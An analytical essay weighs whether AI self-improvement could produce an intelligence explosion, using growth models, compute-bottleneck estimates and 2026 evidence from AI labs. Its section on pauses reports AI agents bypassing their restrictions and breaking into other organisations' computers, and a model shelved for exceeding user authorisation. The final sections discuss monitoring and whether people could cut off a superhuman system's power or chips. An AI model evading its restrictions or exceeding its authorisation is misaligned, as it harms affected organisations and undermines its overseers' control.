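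A full score also can't show how far a system has surpassed the people who set the test. Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that its author already knew and a computer can check, and Ord expects current training methods to work best on this kind of task. The test leaves out deciding which problems are worth posing, which is a large part of a mathematician's job. ARC-AGI-3 scores systems against human players, so a machine that only just matched them could get much the same score as one that far surpassed them.

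## How strong is the resistance when AI improves AI?

Even with no ceiling near the human level, AI might improve slowly because each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this difficulty "recalcitrance". He wrote that the rate at which intelligence rises equals the skilled effort put into raising it divided by the recalcitrance. Growth speeds up if effort rises faster than recalcitrance and slows down if it rises more slowly. Recalcitrance divides the growth rate, whereas drag subtracts from it, but in both cases the outcome depends on whether the resistance keeps up with the drive. Bostrom gave no way of measuring recalcitrance. Economists have a similar equation, and they can estimate parts of it from data.

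### Harder ideas and more researchers

The equation is Charles Jones's:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1 − β</sup>

The exponent λ reflects duplicated work among the L researchers, and β reflects how much harder ideas become to find. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.41 times as fast. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A reduces A's percentage growth rate to 76 per cent of what it was.

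If AI systems do the research and A is the efficiency of their software, L rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A brings extra researchers, who multiply the growth rate by 1.41, and harder ideas, which multiply it by 0.76. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7 per cent. The exponent is 1.1, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. If β is 0.6 instead, the harder ideas multiply the growth rate by 0.66, and it falls by about 7 per cent at each doubling. The exponent is 0.9, so growth is slower than exponential.

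Suppose the first doubling takes a year in both cases. With β = 0.4, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take 7.5 years, and A becomes infinite after about 15. With β = 0.6, the same ten doublings take 14 years, compared with ten years under exponential growth. So a modest error in β can change whether A becomes infinite in the model, but it changes the time to a thousandfold gain by less than a factor of two.

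Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model like this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Thorstad expects growth to slow partly because of β. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find, so a constant research effort yields less and less. The usual evidence is a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

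That shows β is above zero. To rule out an explosion, β has to be larger than λ, and the chip industry is a poor example of that. Over those four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. If AI labour had grown in proportion to transistors, it would easily have outpaced the growing difficulty. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy, productivity rose by only about a third of a doubling for each doubling of research effort, and Thorstad's argument works there. He can also reply that doubling transistors far less than doubles ability, which is his separate argument about returns from hardware. But then the low returns have a cause other than the difficulty of finding ideas.

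### Estimates for software

Growth speeds up exactly when the ratio λ/β is above 1, because that is when the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the return to research. It is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once.

Estimating the return doesn't require knowing λ and β separately. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, growth in research effort must just offset growth in difficulty, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, the return is 1.

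Unfortunately, researchers disagree about both growth rates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the published figures. One group estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, counting only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Estimates for the whole process run from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Another group finds that small models gained only 1.5-fold a year. On the other side of the ratio, staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Different combinations give very different returns:

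| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Specialists who have tried to narrow this down have ended with ranges nearly as wide. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the return could well be above 1. In a companion piece, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their estimates fell on both sides of 1, with "a lot of probability" above it, and they warned that their measures of research effort and results were very imperfect.

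Some of the best data on any kind of software come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers log their tests of proposed changes. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated Stockfish's return at about 0.8, just below the threshold. This doesn't settle much, because chess programs are not language models, but it is a reason not to assume that better data would raise the estimates.

Other feedback loops can also help software research sustain the acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once, so that progress in one makes research in another more productive and higher output funds more research in all of them. Two loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can then do so together. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplified version, the strengths of the loops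 add up, so a software loop of 0.8 and an economic loop of 0.3 together pass the threshold of 1.

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, having AI take over all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They call the simulation simple and calibrated it to recent trends in AI. The 5 per cent is strikingly small, but the six-year figure deserves less weight because it depends on returns, which are very uncertain.

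### When experiments run short

The analysis so far has counted only researchers as an input, but AI research also uses a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on the final training runs of its models, and that most of the rest went on experiments. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

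Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be computing power for experiments and L be research labour, each set to 1 at the start and given equal weight. Research effort is then

F = [½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, the scarcer input holds the other back. The table shows what happens to F when labour increases and computing power stays the same:

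| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| unlimited | 2 | 16 | unlimited |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(KL). When σ is below 1, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by at most 2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>, which is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when it is 0.8. If λ is 0.5, duplication turns a 16-fold rise in effort into a fourfold rise in the speed of progress.

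With a fixed stock of chips and σ below 1, the resistance is strong enough to remove the infinity. Once AI labour is abundant, more of it adds almost nothing, and the exponent on A falls from 1 + λ − β to 1 − β, which is below 1. Progress can still speed up a lot before that happens. Companies also keep buying chips, which raises the ceiling.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how a company's mix of staff and computing power changes when their relative price changes. If computing gets cheaper and companies shift their spending heavily towards it, staff and computing power are good substitutes.

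Whitfill and Wu did the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted all research computing power equally, σ came out at about 2.6, so labour could replace computing power without limit. When they counted how many experiments a company could afford at close to the size of the largest models, σ came out at about zero, so extra labour alone would achieve nothing. The answers differ because the largest models grew so fast that, over ten years, a full-sized experiment became much more expensive even though the price of a unit of computing power fell sharply. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

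The disagreement comes down to whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, then more efficient software makes experiments cheaper along with everything else, and the bottleneck loosens as A rises. If methods have to prove themselves at full size, it doesn't. The finding that efficiency has grown faster in large models than in small ones suggests that size does matter. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

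C = T × min(A, T)

where C is capability and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and any further improvement in the software is useless until somebody adds chips. They also offer a reply. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit the chips they had.

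Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That seems right, because an input stops being a bottleneck when AI can supply it too. But AI can supply more chips only through factories, which take years to build.

More data would help, but surveying research managers may not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In the formula above, doubling the researchers would multiply research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.39 if it is 0.8. No manager could tell those apart, yet a σ of 0.5 implies a ceiling of 2 and a σ of 0.8 implies a ceiling of 16. To distinguish them, a company would have to change one input by a very large factor, for example by giving some teams a huge amount of AI labour and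 no extra chips. The leading companies have been doing roughly this since early 2026, though not as a controlled experiment.

### What takes time however many researchers there are

A company short of computing power can buy more, but it is harder to reduce the time each round of improvement takes. By Ord's theorem, that time determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Training a leading model usually takes a few months. Adding chips shortens the run only up to a point, because each training step starts from the result of the one before. More chips let a company process more examples in each step, but beyond a certain number the extra examples teach the model very little. Better software can also shorten the run. If efficiency quadruples, a model that took three months to train can be matched in about three weeks. But companies have mostly used such gains to train better models instead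 of shortening the run.

Experiments have a similar structure. Many can run in parallel, but one whose design depends on another's result can't start until that result is available. Some effects also appear only late in a long run.

Suppose each generation of models takes a year to develop, with six months of thinking and programming, three months of experiments and three of training. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, a generation takes 6.6 months instead of 12. Even if AI does that work instantly, a generation still takes six months. More than doubling the pace would require shortening the experiments or the training run as well.

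Improvement through chips is slower still. Engineers need a year or more to design a new chip, a wafer of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory, and building a factory takes several years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These odds are judgements rather than measurements. They are lowest for software, the loop that could turn fastest, and highest for chip production, which involves building factories.

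Eth and Davidson considered one way that generation times might keep shrinking, in which AI systems keep shortening the training of their successors. Ord notes that they don't expect this to go on for ever. He would like companies to report how long each round takes, separately for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows, because the reinforcement learning loop is shorter.

Progress could still be uncomfortably fast. In Ord's example, AI speeds up research tenfold but leaves the shape of the progress curve unchanged. Progress would not become infinite or accelerate after the first jump, but each year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate.

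### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to find out whether the software loop is already strong enough. They ask whether there is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress in AI speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay the same. The test multiplies three numbers together and asks whether the product is above 1:

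- the return to research, which they take to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year;
- the effect of efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points;
- the effect of capability on research effort, meaning how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index.

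Nobody knows the third number, which is how much each extra point raises research effort. With the other two fixed, the product passes 1 if that increase is about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so this would require that switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point. The researchers concluded that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

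At 9 per cent a point, the loop already amplifies progress from other sources a good deal. If efficiency doubles, capability rises by 4.5 points and research effort by nearly half, which eventually brings a further 0.56 of a doubling. That brings another 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3 doublings including the first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this kind of ratio the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics. Like an outbreak, the process dies out if the number is below 1 and sustains itself if it is above 1. The paper adds that a system can pass 1 before anybody sees an acceleration, and that progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

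The result depends heavily on the inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the paper, rather than threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent a point to about 7. The loop would then already be strong enough. But the fourfold gain is what employees reported about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Such self-reports have been wrong before. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

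Spreading the gain evenly over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the figure for those points would be just over 15 per cent. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The calculations support their caution, because although "not yet" is the better reading of the data, a plausible change to any one of several inputs would reverse it.

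Most of the other evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents that now write and edit whole files without help. By Anthropic's count, each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with its human researchers' choices. Claude's choice was better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

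In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Despite this rise, Anthropic says it has seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

The two findings are consistent. If AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly, and the people it frees move to the other 74 per cent, the work gets done about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. The eightfold rise in code is also compatible with less than a doubling. Lines of code aren't a fair measure of labour, but if they were, eight times as much labour would raise research effort 1.8 times with σ at 0.5 and 2.5 times with σ at 0.8. That the pace hasn't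 doubled is therefore slight evidence that the bottleneck is tight, or that a lot of the extra code has little value.

OpenAI's figures mostly measure what goes into research. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from a later OpenAI report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows that the median researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

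Researchers presumably wouldn't use so much of a scarce resource if it did nothing for them, but heavy use doesn't show that progress has sped up. If research effort has risen this fast and progress has not, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher. Ramez Naam, who argued in 2014 that each step towards greater intelligence would be harder than the last, looked for the effect on results in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads the performance of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks as flat. This is one critic's reading of a company's own tests, though such evidence would matter most if someone independent could reproduce it.

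METR ran a small independent test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated from interviews that a speed-up of 1 per cent took about 16 hours of human work, worth around 2,500 dollars, but stressed that the figure is very uncertain. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026 with a budget of up to 10,000 dollars, enough to pay people for about four such speed-ups. The models made only small contributions.

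They had a hard starting point, since people had already found the easy gains. But that is normal for frontier research, where rising difficulty should show up first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making a program run faster. Some of those tasks have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. And if training costs come equally from two stages, making one of them a thousand times cheaper only halves the total. The researchers therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve makes up most of the cost.

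An acceleration could also last but remain narrow. The loop depends on AI getting better at improving AI, which might happen without much gain in anything else. Software, mathematics and computational chemistry could advance quickly, because a computer can check much of the work, while progress in less orderly fields stayed slow. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They add that a narrow system trying to improve its score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and the gains could then spread quickly to everything else.

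## Do society and the physical economy supply the resistance?

Benford expected resistance to come less from research than from breakdowns, hostile outsiders and dependence on other people for physical power. Even if AI speeds up its own development, such resistance could keep the effects outside the laboratory small.

Max More supplied the argument that Benford's two paragraphs lacked in his comment for the 1998 symposium. Even if somebody suddenly created a superintelligence, More argued, it would need money to change anything, and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would go on working at their usual pace. The "speed and viscosity of the rest of the world" would therefore limit physical and organisational change. More thought that one superintelligence, or a few, would hardly affect economic growth. His precedent was the office computer, which businesses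 used for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning faster change than anyone was used to, but no discontinuity.

More allowed that physical change might come quickly too if advanced robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) arrived before superintelligence. He didn't say whether institutions resist harder as the pressure on them grows, as viscosity does in Burgers' equation, and this leaves a gap in his argument. If they don't, they only delay the process, and Nielsen can still ask what happens after the delay.

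### Will the obstacles weaken?

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and he asks what a world with plenty of intelligence would run out of. He names five things:

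- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People have laws, habits and governments, which a well-behaved AI would respect.
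- Physical laws set limits of their own.

Amodei treats physical law as absolute but expects several of the other limits to weaken. An AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the system of clinical trials. He expects intelligence to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first, with AI gradually finding ways around the bottlenecks. In a footnote, he says that AI will probably improve AI, but that he thinks this will matter less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will set the pace of science.

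Amodei's best evidence comes from biology, where he thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. The gene-editing method CRISPR uses a bacterial defence that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to think of using it to edit genes. Amodei believes that more and better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often.

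The history of CRISPR also shows that ideas can't speed up every step towards a new treatment. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in 2023, 11 years after the key laboratory work, and much of that time went into testing it in patients. If biologists had come up with the idea in two and a half years instead of 25, and the later steps had taken as long as they did, the whole path would have shrunk from 36 years to 13½, a large gain but well short of tenfold.

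Narayanan and Kapoor expect the obstacles to last. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes their argument, somebody has to invent a method, somebody else has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and then organisations and laws have to change around it. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that the speed of the last stages depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations work out new ways of doing business. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a talk, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

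One of their precedents is the electric factory. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations opened, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

A long delay doesn't by itself make change gradual. Suppose every invention takes exactly 20 years to affect the economy. The inventions of 2026 would then affect it in 2046 and those of 2027 in 2047, so the curve of effects would be just as steep as the curve of inventions. Change will be gradual only if institutions can absorb a limited amount of it each year, however much is waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests such a limit, since a company can't reorganise itself every month. Amodei could answer that AI would help companies reorganise. So the two sides differ over whether institutions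 speed up as AI improves, and the events of 2026 give some evidence on that.

### The pauses

Benford was right that things would go wrong. Most of the pauses of 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents bypassed their restrictions and, in several cases, got into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training again, along with internal use of its best models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended after the company cut off internet access, according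 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | two weeks, over by 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest training run | until 28 August |
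| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | several weeks in the summer |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's best models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | for good, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | at least six weeks, until January 2027 |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | still in force at the end of November |

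OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement arrived nearly two months later.

Every OpenAI pause in the table was therefore a delay, as Nielsen suspected. The two general halts lasted 25 days in total, or 7 per cent of the year, and didn't stop all of the company's work. Stoppages can hold a growing process at a finite level only if they take up an increasing share of the time. Anthropic's latest delay is longer than either of OpenAI's halts, but a few pauses in one year don't establish a trend.

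Automated monitoring is a less conspicuous constraint that has remained in place. OpenAI now uses it on its most capable models during training and in tests that involve tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so the same chips do about five-sixths as much useful work. But that proportion is fixed, and the world's stock of AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, so about eight weeks of growth makes up for the loss.

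Anthropic has adopted one restraint that slows progress proportionally more as progress speeds up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. The wait adds about 8 per cent to a six-month generation of models, but it would double the length of a generation if AI shortened everything else to two weeks. It also sets a minimum generation time, which, by Ord's theorem, rules out an infinity while the rule holds.

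The limit on speed still allows very fast progress. Fourteen-day rounds allow 26 generations a year, and if each one doubled capability, it would grow 67 million-fold in that year. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that Amodei himself has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to investors and competitors.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that voluntary restraint will get much stronger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened the promise in February because it had come to think that one company's pause could leave the world less safe if the others carried on. Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, and said that no incident had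 prompted the delay, so the weakened promise was a poor guide to what the company would do.

Amodei considers a six-week pause in pretraining a large delay. StanislavKrym (2026), in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks can therefore change which company leads, but it has much less effect on when the first company reaches a given level. UNN mentions a METR study from November which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At twice the old pace, a company that lost six weeks would be back on its old schedule six weeks after restarting.

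According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei wants the law to require more caution from everybody, but in the same essay he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In 1998, Vinge worried about a race between two countries, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. He imagined them taking very big chances in the final hours.

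On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). This is closer to a plateau than the other measures, none of which would set a ceiling on capability. To enforce a ceiling, regulators would need every serious competitor to comply. They would also need a way to measure how far a system has surpassed people, which ordinary tests can't measure once scores reach 100 per cent.

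### Power, memory and the neighbours

Physical supply is a better candidate for resistance that keeps up with growth. If the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and their energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, their electricity demand grows about 2.6-fold a year. If AI now uses a quarter of data centres' power, or about 12 gigawatts, this growth would raise its demand to the level of humanity's total energy use in about eight years.

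That won't happen, so the growth of computing power has to slow down by the early 2030s unless efficiency improves much faster. This would be true even if nobody opposed AI, and a clever plan for one data centre wouldn't prevent it. But the constraint is on the number of operations, and better software can still get more out of each one.

The first signs of resistance are local. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres, which completely stops the projects waiting there. But developers can build in another state or bring their own generators, as Elon Musk's company xAI did when it installed gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis. This kind of detour, which Amodei described, adds expense and delay. Using on-site generators also shifts the shortage from grid power to gas turbines, because only a few companies make large ones and their orders are booked years ahead.

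Memory chips have followed a similar course. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. Micron has said that this memory takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, so each AI order displaces a larger amount of memory for phones and laptops. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its own brand. The research firm TrendForce forecast in February 2026 that contract prices for ordinary memory would nearly double in one quarter.

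So far, AI companies have passed much of the shortage on to other buyers by outbidding them. They can't do this indefinitely, because there is only so much output to divert, and a new memory factory takes several years to build. Once they have diverted all they can, growth can be no faster than the increase in factory output.

Benford expected envy and outrage to endanger those who moved ahead. The opposition that has slowed AI down is mostly about electricity bills, water and noise. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted 64 billion dollars' worth of American data-centre projects that had met local opposition by March 2025. Opponents had blocked 18 billion dollars of these and delayed the other 46 billion. Even the blocked projects may have reappeared elsewhere.

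### What happens to the extra work

Vinge didn't expect adoption to be much of an obstacle. In his reply to Sandberg, he predicted an age of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind.

American companies have been slower than that. The share of firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve through those two figures, half of all firms will use AI in a little over three years and nine-tenths in about nine.

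Extrapolating from two points is very rough, but it suggests that adoption by firms will take a decade rather than several. However, the count includes firms that use AI only to draft letters. Reorganizing work around AI may take longer, just as factories adopted electric motors long before anyone rearranged the buildings. Over much the same period, AI went from failing some of the hardest tests to getting nearly perfect scores, while the share of firms using it rose by only half a percentage point a month. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions don't speed up just because the technology does.

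Programmers started using AI early, so their work shows what happens after adoption. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

One simple explanation for the first two numbers is that writing code is 36 per cent of the work of producing a release, and everything else, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, takes as long as before. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then produce 1.3 times as many releases, and making it infinitely fast would produce only 1.56 times as many.

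That ceiling lasts only until AI can do the other 64 per cent too, so Amodei's reading fits as well as More's. A count of releases may also miss improvements in what each one contains. The downloads are harder to dismiss, because better programming doesn't give people more time to try new programs. But a growing share of software may end up serving other software instead of people.

### Has most of humanity taken part?

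Benford predicted that most people would take no part in a singularity and barely notice it. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven, four years after it launched ChatGPT. Few technologies have spread so fast. Vinge's remarks about easy installation fit individual users much better than companies, since a new user needs only a phone or a computer.

The part about not noticing already looks wrong, but nobody has yet taken part in Benford's sense. He imagined participants going "beyond view", with abilities that nobody left behind could follow. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application is still in view, and is using much the same system as a billion other people. We can infer little from the number of users about who would take part in the way Benford imagined.

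The rules on access are more relevant. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first. When a company withholds a model from the public but uses it internally, its staff have access to abilities that the rest of the world doesn't. Restraint on release can therefore widen the gap that Benford had in mind. UNN reports that Anthropic has avoided some of this by also postponing full internal use of one of its models.

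In his symposium comment, Sandberg asked whether technology spreads fast enough to keep the differences between groups finite. Suppose everyone else gets what the leaders have a year later. If capability doubles every year, the leaders are always twice as capable as the rest, but if it doubles every month, the same lag makes them 4,096 times as capable. The rest of humanity can keep following, as Nielsen suggested, and still fall further behind each time progress speeds up. Vinge thought such a divide might run through every country, perhaps even between neighboring city blocks.

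### Would superhuman systems need us?

Vinge's one disagreement with Benford was about dependence, since he expected superhuman beings to have their own infrastructure soon.

At present they would need many people. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. Another company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. The two companies have tens of thousands of employees and depend on miners, chemical plants, shipping lines and power stations.

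Robots can do only a little of this work. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most repeat a few movements in a space that people have arranged for them. Humanoid robots, which might eventually work anywhere a person can, are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025.

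The Japanese manufacturer FANUC has used robots to build other robots since 2001, in a factory that can run for up to 30 days with nobody inside. The factory is the closest thing to what Vinge had in mind, but it still relies on people for materials, chips and repairs.

Amodei expects humans to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time. He also points out that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the people who do the remaining 10 per cent become far more productive. Suppose, for example, that a chip factory and its power supply take 10,000 person-years to build. If machines do 90 per cent of the work, the same workforce can build ten times as many factories. At 99 per cent, it can build a hundred times as many. The number of workers still limits how many factories can be built, but this limit rises as machines do more of the work, and disappears when they do all of it.

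Needing people is also a weaker constraint than Benford supposed. AI companies already attract enormous amounts of the money and cooperation that More said a superintelligence would have to obtain. KTVU reports that Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars when it sold shares to the public in November. A system that could order materials and direct technicians through a computer, as Amodei imagines, would depend on people much as a company depends on its suppliers. Suppliers can hold back a customer only if they refuse together, and most would have no particular reason to refuse and no way of knowing who the customer was.

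The doubtful part of Vinge's claim is therefore "soon". A machine that could do every job in the supply chain would still have to build mines, power stations and chip factories, and the factories alone take years. Until it had them, people could cut off its power or chip supply if they acted together. Benford would be right during that time, but nothing in the evidence from robotics or chip making suggests that he would be right permanently.
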